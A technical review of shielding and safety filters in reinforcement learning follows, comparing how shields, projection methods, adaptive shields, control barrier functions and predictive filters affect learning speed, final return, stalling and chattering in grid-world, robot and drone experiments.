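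When the agent could observe the full state, REINFORCE learned the best policy quickly in all six tasks, even without a shield. The large gains from shielding in these experiments therefore depend partly on how hard the original tasks were. Rewarding progress towards the goal sped up early learning but could lower the final return, apparently because it encouraged unshielded agents to take risks. The shield improved returns under both this reward and the original one.

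### Switching the shield off

Carr and colleagues also tested whether a shield could serve as a temporary training aid. Some agents lost the shield completely after 1,000 episodes. For others, the shield acted with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0.

| REINFORCE, average over six tasks | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
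| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

The agents whose shield was suddenly removed could not have committed any violations in the first 1,000 episodes, when the shield was on, so all their violations came in the remaining 4,000, and they failed in about 47% of those. They still earned more reward than agents that had never had a shield, because they had already found the goal and learned something about how to reach it. But they had little experience of what happened after an unsafe action.

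The gradual method supplied that experience in small amounts, since the shield occasionally let an unsafe action through, and the agent received the penalty, but still blocked most of the others. These agents earned about as much as those with a permanent shield. The 27 violations during training understate the risk of the unprotected policy, because the shield was still partly active for part of it. The 5 violations after training are better evidence that the agents had learned to avoid danger themselves. Huang and Ontañón's harvesting agents had no such transition and lost return when their mask was removed.

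Gradually switching off the shield still requires some real failures, so it suits simulators and tasks where a violation is undesirable but not dangerous. It is most useful when the shield is too conservative to keep, because the agent can find the goal with the shield's help and then learn the better routes that the shield blocked.

### Tasks in which the shield made little difference

In Evade, the shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the exit from about 1% to 8%, but it only slightly improved the trained REINFORCE agent. Carr and colleagues explain that the shield often blocked nothing. When it did block a move, the agent usually had an equally good one available or could scan the grid to locate the other robot. Even without the shield, the moves it would have blocked rarely led to a collision.

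Even the rise in success rate from 1% to 8% may bring little benefit per step. The shielded agent cannot be caught, so it fails only by running out of time, and an episode of Evade can last 350 steps. At an 8% success rate, it would need up to about 4,400 steps per success. An unshielded agent with a 1% success rate would need the same number if its episodes averaged 44 steps. The main difficulty in Evade is finding the exit, and the shield does not guide the agent towards it.

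In Refuel, the shield could make the agent perform worse when episodes were very short. The rover's movements are uncertain, so the shield sends it back to recharge whenever it might otherwise drift too far from a charging station, and it may need several attempts to cross the grid. In very short episodes, the shielded rover ran out of time, while an unshielded rover risked running out of energy and often reached the goal in under 13 steps. With longer episodes, this advantage faded and the shielded rover approached the best policy.

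*Automata Learning meets Shielding* shows how the layout of a grid world changes the effect of shielding. It compared shielded and unshielded Q-learning in 24 worlds (three layouts in eight sizes each) and repeated every experiment 30 times. The agent gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for falling into a pit and 0.5 for each step. On slippery tiles it could slide in an unintended direction. Each run lasted 30,000 episodes of up to 200 steps, and the method rebuilt the shield from the agent's experience every 1,000 episodes.

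In the "zigzag" layout, the straight route to the goal ran over slippery tiles beside a series of pits. The shield made almost no difference in the three smallest worlds. In the fourth, shielded agents started to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents did not reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 episodes. This pattern is consistent with each extra pair of pits adding another chance to fail. An agent that got past each pair half the time would pass two pairs in 25% of its episodes, but eight pairs in 0.4%.

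In the layout with walls, the shield similarly made little difference in the three smallest worlds but helped in the larger ones. In the "slippery shortcuts" layout, however, it hardly changed the return or the number of violations at any size. The researchers suggest that the pits lay farther from the best routes, so the agents found safe paths without help. The slippery tiles alone did not make the shield useful, because a shield can prevent many failures only if the agent has to cross dangerous ground to reach the reward.

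The shielded zigzag agents did worse than unshielded agents on some measures. In the fourth world, they needed about 3,000 episodes to go from first reaching the goal to reaching it regularly, compared with about 1,000 for unshielded agents. Their results also varied more between runs. In the largest world, the number of violations still differed widely between runs at the end of training, possibly because some of the learned models had missed information relevant to safety.

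### The cost of building a shield

The zigzag agents had to fall into pits before their shield could learn where the danger was. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, tried to prevent more failures by generalizing from each one. Their method builds a model of the environment during training and merges situations in which the same actions have had similar results. This lets the shield block an action that the agent has never tried if a similar action caused a failure.

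With little data, the standard merging method often labels safe actions as unsafe, which would keep the agent from exploring. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two situations only if a long enough stretch of experience supports it, and their shield allows actions it has no information about. The shield significantly reduced the number of undesired events during training and often improved the final policy. Building and using it took extra computing time, which the researchers did not consider prohibitive.

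Extra computing time can cancel a gain in sample efficiency. In the 30-step example, the shielded agent needs 30 steps and the unshielded agent needs 140. If the shield made each step take five times as long, the unshielded agent would reach the goal sooner.

Computing a shield in advance adds little computation to each step but delays the start of training. Alshiekh and colleagues needed about two seconds to compute the car's shield, while Jansen and colleagues needed about ten minutes for the smallest Pac-Man maze and five and a half hours for the largest. An unshielded agent in a fast simulator could play many games in that time, but the computation could easily be worthwhile for a physical robot, where each crash means repairs.

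### When to expect a speed-up

A quick way to test whether a shield is likely to speed up early learning is to run a random policy with and without it before training. In each case, the average episode length divided by the share of successful episodes gives the number of steps per success. In Obstacle, this is roughly 240 steps without the shield and 47 with it, so faster early learning is likely. If the two numbers are close, the shield may still prevent accidents, but it probably won't speed up learning much. The test needs a simulator or a task in which failures are harmless, because the unshielded policy will fail often.

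The test also detects shields that protect the agent from the wrong things. A shield that covers only some of the ways to lose, like the one in Seaquest, would barely change the number of steps per success. A shield that forces long detours, as in Refuel, could increase it. The intervention rate alone would be misleading in both cases, since a shield can intervene often without helping the agent reach the goal.

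A random policy's performance is a weaker guide to later training. An agent that receives frequent rewards for progress, or that can observe the full state, may soon learn to avoid danger without a shield, in which case even a large initial advantage is brief. The advantage lasts longest when the reward is sparse and the only path to it passes many hazards, as in the largest zigzag worlds.

The learning algorithm also has to make use of the better data. REINFORCE learns from complete episodes, so it benefits directly when more of them end at the goal. An algorithm trained for a fixed number of steps benefits less, because each successful episode uses more of those steps than a quick crash would.

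## When a shield lowers the best return an agent can reach

An agent that learns faster early on can still end up with a poor policy. If the best route needs an action that the shield blocks, the agent cannot learn that route however long it trains. This is one reason researchers often expect shielding to reduce performance. Oh and colleagues cite four papers from 2019 to 2023 for this view, which they dispute. Whether they are right depends on what the shielded agent's return is compared with.

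### Two routes past a pit

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. The short route takes 6 steps and passes a pit on steps 3 and 4, where the robot may slip and fall in. The long route takes 12 steps and is completely safe. The robot loses 1 point per step and gains 20 for reaching the goal, and a fall ends the episode. The safety requirement allows a slip risk of at most 0.005 per step.

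The long route returns 20 − 12 = 8. With a slip risk of p on each of the two dangerous steps, the short route returns on average

14(1 − p)² − 3p − 4p(1 − p).

The first term is for reaching the goal, and the other two are for falling on step 3 or step 4.

If the shield's model estimates the slip risk at 0.01, the shield blocks the short route and the robot earns a return of 8. The true risk determines how much return this loses and why.

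| True slip risk | V_free | V_safe | V_shield | Loss | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.65 | 8 | 8 | 5.65 | Constraint cost |
| 0.001 | 13.97 | 13.97 | 8 | 5.97 | Conservatism cost |

The robot takes the same route and earns the same return in both cases, so its learning curve cannot show whether the safety requirement or an error in the shield's risk estimate is lowering the return. If the true risk is 0.01, a more accurate shield would not help, and the designer would have to relax the requirement or put a railing around the pit. If the true risk is 0.001, correcting the shield's estimate would recover the full 5.97 points.

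How much the safety requirement lowers the best return also depends on how heavily the reward function penalises a fall. Here a fall only ends the episode. If it also subtracted 284 points, the short route would return about 8 at a risk of 0.01, and the safety requirement would not lower the best return.

### The theorem on perfect filters

Oh and colleagues study the stricter requirement that the probability of ever failing must be zero. Their perfect filter φ maps an action a proposed in state s to an executed action φ(s, a), which is a itself if a is safe and a different, safe action if not.

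The filtered decision process is the environment as the agent experiences it through this filter. Its states are those in the safe set. The agent can still propose any action, but the next state and reward depend on φ(s, a). The agent needs no information about the filter.

The theorem has three parts. First, the agent never leaves the safe set during training, whatever algorithm it uses. Second, an algorithm that converges in ordinary discounted decision processes with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered process. Third, a policy within ε of the best return in the filtered process is also within ε of the best return of any safe policy in the original environment, as long as the same filter stays on.

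The third part follows from the Bellman equation, which defines the best value of a state as the highest value of any action available there:

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)],

where r is the reward and E V(s′) is the expected value of the next state. Suppose a drone can fly west, worth 4, hover, worth 2, or fly north into a wall. The filter replaces north with west. In the filtered process, the three proposals are worth 4, 2 and 4, with a maximum of 4. The two safe actions in the original environment are worth 4 and 2, also with a maximum of 4.

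A perfect filter can output every safe action and no others, so the maximum over its outputs always equals the maximum over safe actions. The filtered process and the process restricted to safe actions therefore have the same Bellman equation. With a discount factor below 1, this equation has only one solution, so the best values are equal in every state.

In the drone example, the filter has to stay on because proposing north is as good as proposing west. The theorem also compares the filtered agent with the best safe policy, not the best policy overall, so it rules out a loss of return from an overly conservative filter but not from the safety constraint itself.

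### When the assumptions fail

Requiring zero risk can itself lower the best return an agent can reach. With a slip risk of 0.001 at the pit, a perfect filter would block the short route, and the loss of 5.97 would become a constraint cost. The proof could be adapted to a limit on the risk of each step, because such a limit also determines which actions are allowed in each state. It would not work for a limit on the risk of a whole episode. Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can guarantee such a limit and still allow every policy that meets it.

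Every episode must also start inside the safe set. Oh and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee safety from any state outside it, so a filter switched on too late cannot guarantee safety. Starting inside the set is easy to arrange in a simulator but harder for a driver-assistance system that takes over in the middle of an emergency.

The assumption that a perfect filter exists is harder to meet. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard exact method does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. Designers of larger systems have to approximate the safe set, and a cautious approximation leaves out some safe actions. For example, if a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but can't drive straight on, its safe steering angles form two separate ranges. Projection methods often require a single connected range, so the designer may have to exclude one side. If the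 shorter route is on that side, this caution lowers the best return the car can reach.

The environment, the reward function and the shield must also stay the same over time. This assumption fails if a robot's brakes wear out or if the shield changes during training.

The convergence result requires the filtered process to meet the algorithm's usual conditions, including sufficient exploration of states and actions, and it gives no rate of convergence. An agent with a perfect filter can therefore still have a large learning shortfall at the end of a realistic training run.

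### Two tasks in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested filtered learning in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, using a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. It earned reward for getting closer to the point and a bonus for reaching it. In the Circle task, it earned more reward the faster it drove and the closer it stayed to a circle inside a square wall. Crossing the wall was a violation.

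The car's observations contained 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle, too many for an exact filter. The researchers first spent 2 million steps training a fallback policy and a network that estimates safety. They then built two filters from these:

- The value-based filter uses the network's estimate to decide whether to allow the proposed action or switch to the fallback.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, over a horizon of 100 steps. It allows the action only if the car can safely slow almost to a stop. Because a stopped car is safe in these tasks, this filter can guarantee safety even though its fallback policy is learned.

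The agents with either filter learned using SAC. The two baselines were unfiltered SAC, where each violation ended the episode, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected number of violations but does not check individual actions. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

| Method | Violations, Goal | Final return, Goal | Violations, Circle | Final return, Circle |
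|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | None | Similar to SAC | None | Highest |
| SAC, value-based filter | Fewer than either baseline | Similar to SAC | Fewer than either baseline | Similar to SAC |
| SAC, no filter | Second most | Similar to both filters | Most | Below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | Most | Much lower | Second most | Very low |

CPO learned slowly. With more training, it matched the other methods on Goal, and on Circle it matched the value-based filter but stayed below the rollout-based one.

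The rollout-based filter also sped up learning substantially on Circle but hardly at all on Goal. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward explains the difference. Circle rewards speed close to a wall, so an unfiltered agent that seeks more reward also crashes more. The filter removes these crashes, so more of the data comes from fast, safe driving. In Goal, the shortest path often avoids the pillars anyway, so the filter has fewer failures to prevent.

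The theorem cannot explain why the filtered agent beat unfiltered SAC on Circle. An unfiltered policy could copy every action the filtered agent executes, so its best possible return is at least as high. SAC levelled off at a lower return than the filtered agent reached, so it fell further short of its best possible return than the filtered agent did of its own.

The count of zero violations covers only the training of the task policy, not the 2 million steps used to train the fallback policy. That is 20 times the number of training steps for Goal and 13 times the number for Circle, although one fallback can serve many tasks in the same environment. The researchers chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the best return and fewest violations. CPO's poor results may be partly due to its smaller networks, which had 64 neurons per layer, compared with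 256 for the SAC agents.

### How failures can push an agent onto a longer route

An unshielded agent can settle for less than the best return it could reach because failures discourage it from using a good route. The 2023 paper *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization* by Dey, Dasgupta and Dey gives an example in which a volcanic crater lies between a robot and a treasure. The shortest path takes 4 moves and passes beside the crater, while a detour takes 8. If the robot falls in several times from the cell beside the crater, it may learn to avoid that cell and take the detour. A shield that blocks only the fatal move lets the robot find the short path.

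However, the robot may then never learn to avoid the fatal move itself. The method that Dey and colleagues propose, PSPO, tries to teach it this without discouraging it from the short path. Training alternates between three phases:

1. The agent explores with a shield that learns from its violations. If the shield blocks a proposal, the agent draws another, and the algorithm stores the blocked one separately with a penalty.
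2. PPO updates the main policy using the actions the agent executed.
3. An auxiliary policy trains on both the executed and the blocked actions. The main policy then imitates it in the states where something unsafe came up, while staying close to its own earlier behaviour elsewhere.

Dey and colleagues added safety limits to four standard control tasks and compared PSPO with PPO on them. For both methods, a violation brought a penalty and ended the episode.

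| Task | Failed episodes, PPO | Failed episodes, PSPO | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 813 of 1,510 | 715 of 1,408 | 12% |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,807 of 2,120 | 1,505 of 1,823 | 17% |
| Lunar lander, discrete actions | 552 of 1,108 | 421 of 1,144 | 24% |
| Lunar lander, continuous actions | 591 of 1,417 | 263 of 1,099 | 55% |

PSPO's return was similar to PPO's on the cart and the pendulum and higher on the continuous lander. These results do not show that shielding generally lowers return, but they also do not isolate the shield's effect. On the cart and the continuous lander, the shield could block an action only if the predicted probability of failure was 1.00, and it may have blocked none. Most of the improvement on the continuous lander may therefore have come from the auxiliary policy.

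The threshold can also affect the final return. Dey and colleagues tried several values on the inverted pendulum, and 0.9 gave the best return and the fewest violations. Lower thresholds made the shield block more actions that were safe.

### When projection misleads the learning algorithm

A shield can allow the best safe policy and still prevent the learning algorithm from finding it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows how this can happen with projection.

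Suppose a car chooses an acceleration u and a steering angle v, in arbitrary units, and its expected return is

Q(u, v) = 10 − (u − 2)² − v² − 1.6(u − 2)v.

The best action is acceleration u = 2 and steering v = 0, with a return of 10. If only accelerations up to 1 are safe, projection reduces u to 1 and leaves v at 0, for a return of 9. But a slower car should steer more, and the return rises to 9.64 with u = 1 and v = 0.8. Projection finds the safe action closest to the original choice, which is not necessarily the safe action with the highest return.

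In Q-learning, a shield can make the result suboptimal if the algorithm picks the action with the highest estimated value and the shield then projects that action onto the safe set. This can happen even when the estimates are perfect for all safe actions. Gros and colleagues prove that the algorithm can avoid this loss by searching for the highest estimate among the safe actions only.

Algorithms that follow the slope of Q have a different problem. A neural network's parameters usually affect several parts of an action at once. Suppose one parameter θ controls both acceleration, u = 2 + θ, and steering, v = −θ. At θ = 0, the policy proposes u = 2 and v = 0, but the executed action is u = 1 and v = 0. At the executed action, Q rises by 2 per unit of acceleration and 1.6 per unit of steering.

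An algorithm that ignores the projection calculates the effect of raising θ as 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, so it raises θ. But the shield cancels the extra acceleration and only the worse steering reaches the car, so the true effect is −1.6. If the algorithm continues, it settles at θ = 1, where the executed action has a return of 6.4. With the correct slope, it would reach θ = −0.8 and a return of 9.64.

Gros and colleagues correct the policy gradient with a matrix that removes changes to the action that the projection would cancel. For stochastic policies, they use the probability of the action the policy proposed and the outcome of the action that was executed. They tested the stochastic version on a small simulated system but did not measure how much return an uncorrected algorithm would lose.

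Markgraf and colleagues later proved that the best possible return is the same whether the designer treats projection as part of the environment or as part of the policy. The two approaches also produce identical updates for algorithms such as A2C, which estimate the value of states but not of individual actions. The updates differ for algorithms such as TD3.

Markgraf and colleagues tested two remedies for the failed TD3 runs that had projection built into the policy. One adds the distance between the proposed and executed actions to the policy's training loss, which can bring proposals back only to the edge of the safe range. The other trains a second critic to predict future distance penalties, and it can also move proposals inside the range.

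Both remedies improved TD3's return on all four tasks. The second critic did better on the pendulum, the quadrotor and the building's energy system, where good actions often lie well inside the safe range. The simpler loss did better on the navigation task, where the shortest path runs along the edge of the safe range. On every task, at least one remedy matched or beat the version with projection in the environment and a penalty in the reward. However, building projection into the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The comparison used the best of four penalty weights for each method, so an untuned weight could give a worse result.

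### Shields that loosen as they learn

In the pit example, the 5.97-point loss came from an inaccurate risk estimate. An adaptive shield can correct such an estimate using data from training. Brorholt and colleagues developed a method for environments where the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent counts the transitions it experiences, and every 1,000 episodes the algorithm updates its probability estimates and computes a new shield.

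Most versions estimate a range for each probability. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper end of the range and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower end and allows it. More data narrow the range, so a robust shield usually allows more actions over time.

This can take a lot of data when the risks are small. At the pit, the robot would need about 600 passes without a slip to show with 95% confidence that the risk on a step is below 0.005. Even if the true risk is 0.001, the robot has a 45% chance of slipping at least once in 600 passes, and it would then need more. One method that Brorholt and colleagues tested calculates its ranges with Hoeffding's inequality, which makes few assumptions about the data. With that inequality, distinguishing a risk of 0.001 from 0.005 would take over 100,000 passes.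 This helps explain why the robust shield based on this method sometimes never became precise enough.

Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random, so that it also collects data on blocked actions. If the robot at the pit had four possible actions, it would try a given blocked action on only 1.25% of its visits to that state, so trying it 600 times would take about 48,000 visits.

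Brorholt and colleagues compared their adaptive shields with an ideal shield that used the true probabilities, repeating each experiment 100 times. In one environment, an ant had to get past a predator to reach its goal. The closer the ant came to the predator, the more likely it was to slip towards it. The ant explored fairly freely around its route with the ideal shield. With the robust adaptive shields, it found the goal but mostly kept to a few narrow paths. When they restricted random exploration to actions the shield allowed, agents in this environment and in the gravity environment missed better routes.

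Updating the shield can also temporarily reduce the agent's reward. Before the first update, the robust shield has no data and rates almost every action as unsafe, so it allows only those close to the safest one. The first update, after 1,000 episodes, allows a very different set of actions, and the agent's policy no longer suits the actions available. Reward fell at this point in the ant environment, the gravity environment and one with sinkholes, then recovered as the policy adapted.

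The best time between updates varied widely. The table gives the final return, with the share of unsafe episodes in brackets.

| Episodes between updates | Ant and predator | Gravity well | Sinkholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 (9.7%) | −2.32 (0.0%) | 78.71 (5.4%) |
| 500 | −10.46 (11.0%) | 2.95 (1.9%) | 84.78 (4.1%) |
| 1,000 | 5.27 (4.5%) | 8.27 (3.9%) | 57.05 (3.6%) |
| 1,500 | 6.17 (3.7%) | 11.02 (3.5%) | 54.40 (3.6%) |
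| 2,000 | 6.06 (4.0%) | 12.92 (8.2%) | 57.93 (3.6%) |

Updating the shield frequently greatly reduced the return in the first two environments, possibly because the first new shield relied on too little data and the agent had less time to adapt to each new shield. But in the sinkhole environment, frequent updates gave the highest returns. Even the best result in the gravity environment, 12.92, was well below the 19.86 that agents reached with the ideal shield.

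A robust shield can also favour a risky route because the agent uses it often. Frequent visits narrow the range of estimated risk for that route, while a safer but rarely visited route keeps a wide range, so the shield rates it as riskier. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, this led the adaptive agent to a policy with slightly higher risk and return than the one produced with the ideal shield.

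Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield to encourage exploration and making it stricter later, but this leads to more failures early in training. If the true risk of falling into the pit were 0.01 per pass, the agent would fall about six times in 600 passes.

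## Freezing, stalling and oscillation near a constraint boundary

An agent can meet every safety requirement without doing anything useful. Carr and colleagues' unshielded agent learned to wait in a corner, so stalling can occur without a shield. A shield can also cause stalling by slowing every approach to a boundary, cancelling all motion in front of an obstacle, leaving the agent nothing to do except brake, or pushing back against a policy that keeps pushing forward. These problems may produce similar learning curves, but training with the shield active removes only some of them.

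### A speed limit that shrinks near the wall

Many shields for robots use a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, give the condition that the executed action has to meet:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α(h) is zero on the boundary and grows with h. The robot may approach the boundary quickly from far away, but has to slow down as it gets closer.

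Suppose h is a robot's distance to a wall in metres and α(h) is 0.5h, so the robot's speed towards the wall, in metres per second, may not exceed half that distance. If the robot starts 1 m from the wall and always drives at the limit, its distance after t seconds is e^(−0.5t) metres. It needs ln(10) / 0.5, or 4.6 seconds, to reach a goal 0.1 m from the wall, compared with 0.9 seconds at a steady 1 metre per second. If episodes last 3 seconds, the robot ends each one at least 0.12 m short of the goal.

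Training cannot remove this problem, because the speed limit applies whatever action the policy proposes. With 5-second episodes, the agent could barely reach the goal in time. An inexperienced agent driving at half the permitted speed would need 9.2 seconds, so it would still never receive the reward for reaching the goal.

The remedy is to adjust the shield as far as the robot's brakes allow. If they can slow it by 1 metre per second every second, the robot could safely drive at 1 metre per second until it was 0.5 m from the wall and then brake. It would pass the goal after about 1.05 seconds and stop at the wall. Most of the 4.6 seconds is therefore due to the shield's speed limit being stricter than the brakes require. Doubling the factor from 0.5 to 1 would cut the time to 2.3 seconds, which fits into the original episode. With a factor above 1, the speed limit could fall faster than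 the robot can brake.

### An obstacle straight ahead

Suppose a robot is driving south towards its goal and a round obstacle lies directly in its way. At the obstacle's northern edge, the policy proposes a velocity of 1 south and 0 east. The shield must remove all southward motion, so the nearest safe velocity is zero and the robot stops. If the policy had proposed 1 south and 0.1 east, projection would have kept the eastward part, and the robot would have crept around the obstacle.

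Reis and colleagues show that a resting point on an obstacle can attract robots from a wide area, so stalling does not require perfect alignment. Their controller combines the barrier condition with a function V that measures how far the robot is from its goal. It is designed to reduce V at every moment, but relaxes this requirement when it conflicts with safety. For a robot whose velocity the controller sets directly, resting points can occur where the slopes of V and h line up. Such a point is stable if V curves more sharply there than the obstacle does.

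In their simulations, the goal is at (0, 0), the obstacle has a radius of 1.5 and its centre is at (0, 3). The goal function is

V = ½(6x² + y²),

so a sideways error counts six times as much as an error in the forward direction. At the top of the obstacle, V is 10.1. To get around it on either side, the robot would have to let V rise to 12.2 before it could fall, so the controller steers it back to the top. With V = ½(x² + y²), V would fall as soon as the robot moved sideways, and the robot would slide off. In the paper's example, even a robot that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, failed to reach the goal.

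Reis and colleagues remove these resting points by rotating V when the robot is near the obstacle, so its slope never lines up with the slope of h. They prove that no resting point remains on the boundary of a convex obstacle, and the robots reached the goal from the same starting positions in simulations of three systems. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) later located every possible resting point for a broader class of systems and proposed another modified controller. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) extends the analysis to robots that circle forever or drift away without limit.

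Training with the shield active can remove this kind of stall, because the safe detour still exists. Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter does not lower the best return a safe policy can achieve. But the agent has to discover the detour. If its reward at each step were the reduction in V, it would first lose about 2 points by going around the obstacle and then gain about 12. An agent that explored with single random moves would lose a little reward each time and steer back to the top. It would need to make several sideways moves in a row to discover that the detour gains more reward than it loses.

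### A fallback policy that only stops

A different kind of stall occurs when the shield cannot verify that the proposed action is safe and switches to a fallback policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced a widely used design of this type. Like the rollout-based filter of Oh and colleagues, it checks the proposed action by simulating that action followed by the fallback policy.

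The fallback usually has no information about the task. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects learning in eight tasks with moving obstacles. In the hardest task, the goal lies inside two thick, rotating circular walls, each with an opening. When the agent tried to pass through the first opening, the fallback pushed it back out. At the end of training, most agents still could not get past the first wall.

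Training often made this worse. As the agents explored less and headed more directly for the goal, obstacles blocked them more often, and in many settings the number of interventions rose. The fallback's actions also gave the agents no examples of how to get past the obstacles.

Banerjee and colleagues call the loss "recovery regret". In a state where the fallback takes over, it is the difference between the best return possible from that state and the best return possible after the fallback's next action. They average this difference over the states the agent visits.

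Their remedy, dynamic model predictive shielding, keeps the safety check but replaces the fallback's action with a planned one. The planner searches for a sequence of n + 1 actions, a₀ to aₙ, that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where Q is the agent's own estimate of the return from taking the last action, aₙ, and continuing from there. Every state along the way must be one from which the original fallback could still stop safely. The agent executes only the first action of the plan, and the original fallback takes over if the planner finds no plan. The algorithm stores the blocked proposal with a large penalty and the planned action with its actual reward, so the policy also learns how to get past the obstacle.

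The table compares the two shields with a planning horizon of five steps. Each result is an average over five training runs. The "free" robot can accelerate in any direction, while the "wheeled" robot steers with two driven wheels.

| Task | Robot | Interventions per episode, stopping | Interventions per episode, planning | Final return, stopping | Final return, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
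| Moving obstacles | Free | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| One wall | Free | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two walls | Free | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two thick walls | Free | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles | Wheeled | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| One wall | Wheeled | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Two walls | Wheeled | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Two thick walls | Wheeled | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

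Planning helped most on the tasks where the stopping fallback intervened most. The exception was the wheeled robot among moving obstacles, which still triggered the shield 105 times per episode and barely improved its return. The figures for the eight tasks average 21.3 interventions with planning and 90.4 without, a 76% reduction. The paper's text gives averages of 24.7 and 124.1 without explaining the discrepancy.

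Even the stopping fallback gave higher returns than three methods without a shield. CPO, TD3 with a penalty for violations, and a version of PPO that adjusts its penalty during training ended with negative returns on all eight tasks. Banerjee and colleagues explain that harsh penalties taught these agents to avoid the goal along with the obstacles.

The planner depends on the agent's value estimate, which is poor at first. Early in training, one agent spent much of an episode trying to cross the second wall, retreating and getting stuck. The researchers prove that recovery regret shrinks in proportion to γⁿ if the planner has unlimited search time. This guarantee is weak when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, five extra planning steps reduce the bound by only 5%. In the experiments, a one-step plan did not work, but a short horizon eventually matched a longer one.

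The method also needs a deterministic environment and an exact model of it. Planning took 0.4 seconds on each step where the shield intervened, using unoptimised code on a single processor core, which is too slow for a robot that has to act 25 times per second.

### When the rules allow no action

A shield can also run out of permitted actions because its rules conflict. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. One rule requires the pump to run after the water gets high. Another requires it to stay off after methane appears, because running it could cause an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the shield can permit neither "on" nor "off".

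Training with the shield active does not prepare the agent for this situation if the assumption holds throughout training. Georgescu and colleagues trained agents for 200,000 steps under the original assumption, then tested them in a mine where that assumption could fail. One agent's shield enforced both rules but allowed any action when they conflicted. That agent met the requirements in every training episode but in no test episode.

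The adaptive shield monitors the assumptions. When one fails, a program looks for a weaker set of assumptions and, if necessary, weaker rules that the agent can still satisfy. For the mine, the new rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. The agent with this shield met the repaired requirements in all test episodes, with an average reward of −765. A fixed controller built from the repaired rules complied equally well but earned only −1,018, because it could not adapt its pumping to the reward.

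The requirements can also include reaching a goal, such as eventually clearing any high water. This is called a liveness requirement, while a safety requirement only forbids bad events. Including the liveness requirement exposed another way to get stuck, because the pump could never run if methane never went away. The designers therefore had to assume that methane repeatedly clears for at least two steps in a row. Without the liveness requirement, a shield that always kept the pump off might have seemed adequate.

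A shield that respects a liveness requirement blocks actions that would make the goal permanently unreachable. However, the shield of Georgescu and colleagues does not force the agent to pursue the goal, so the agent still needs a reward that makes it move. For example, a drone that hovered outside an open doorway forever would pass the shield's check at every step, because it could always fly through later.

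Sometimes a shield has to drop goals that the agent can no longer achieve safely. In a version of Seaquest, Georgescu and colleagues made the submarine's oxygen run out twice as fast once it fell below a threshold, so the submarine could no longer reach some divers and return in time. In testing, a shield built on the old oxygen model scored 0. The adaptive shield dropped only the impossible goals and scored 58.8, while a shield that had the correct model from the start scored 75.6. These last two shields kept every test episode safe. CPO was also safe in every episode, but its policy was overly cautious and scored only 20.

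### Chattering

An agent may also keep moving without making progress. Suppose a drone's policy proposes flying forward, towards a limit it must not cross. The shield allows this until the last moment and then sends the drone backwards. Once the drone has moved back a little, flying forward is safe again, so the shield allows it and the cycle repeats, a pattern engineers call chattering.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, trace the problem to how the filter chooses its correction. A standard predictive filter plans a safe path several steps ahead, but minimises the difference between the proposed and executed actions only for the next step. It therefore has no reason to make a small correction now to avoid a large one later. Their filter minimises a weighted sum over M steps,

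J = Σ w(j) ‖π(xⱼ) − uⱼ‖², for j = 0 to M − 1,

where π(xⱼ) is the action the policy is likely to propose j steps ahead, uⱼ is the filter's planned action and w(j) is 0.85ʲ. To estimate the future proposals, the filter simulates the policy on a model of the drone. With M = 1, it is the standard filter.

The researchers tested each filter in five trials of 497 time steps on a small real drone, a Crazyflie 2.0. A conventional controller tried to fly the drone back and forth along a path that spanned ±1.5 m and reached about 0.94 m/s, but the filter limited it to ±0.75 m and 0.5 m/s.

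| Filter | Rate of change of inputs | Largest correction | Steps corrected | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1 | 30.26 | 0.46 m | 76 | 15% |
| M = 2 | 23.21 | 0.45 m | 81 | 16% |
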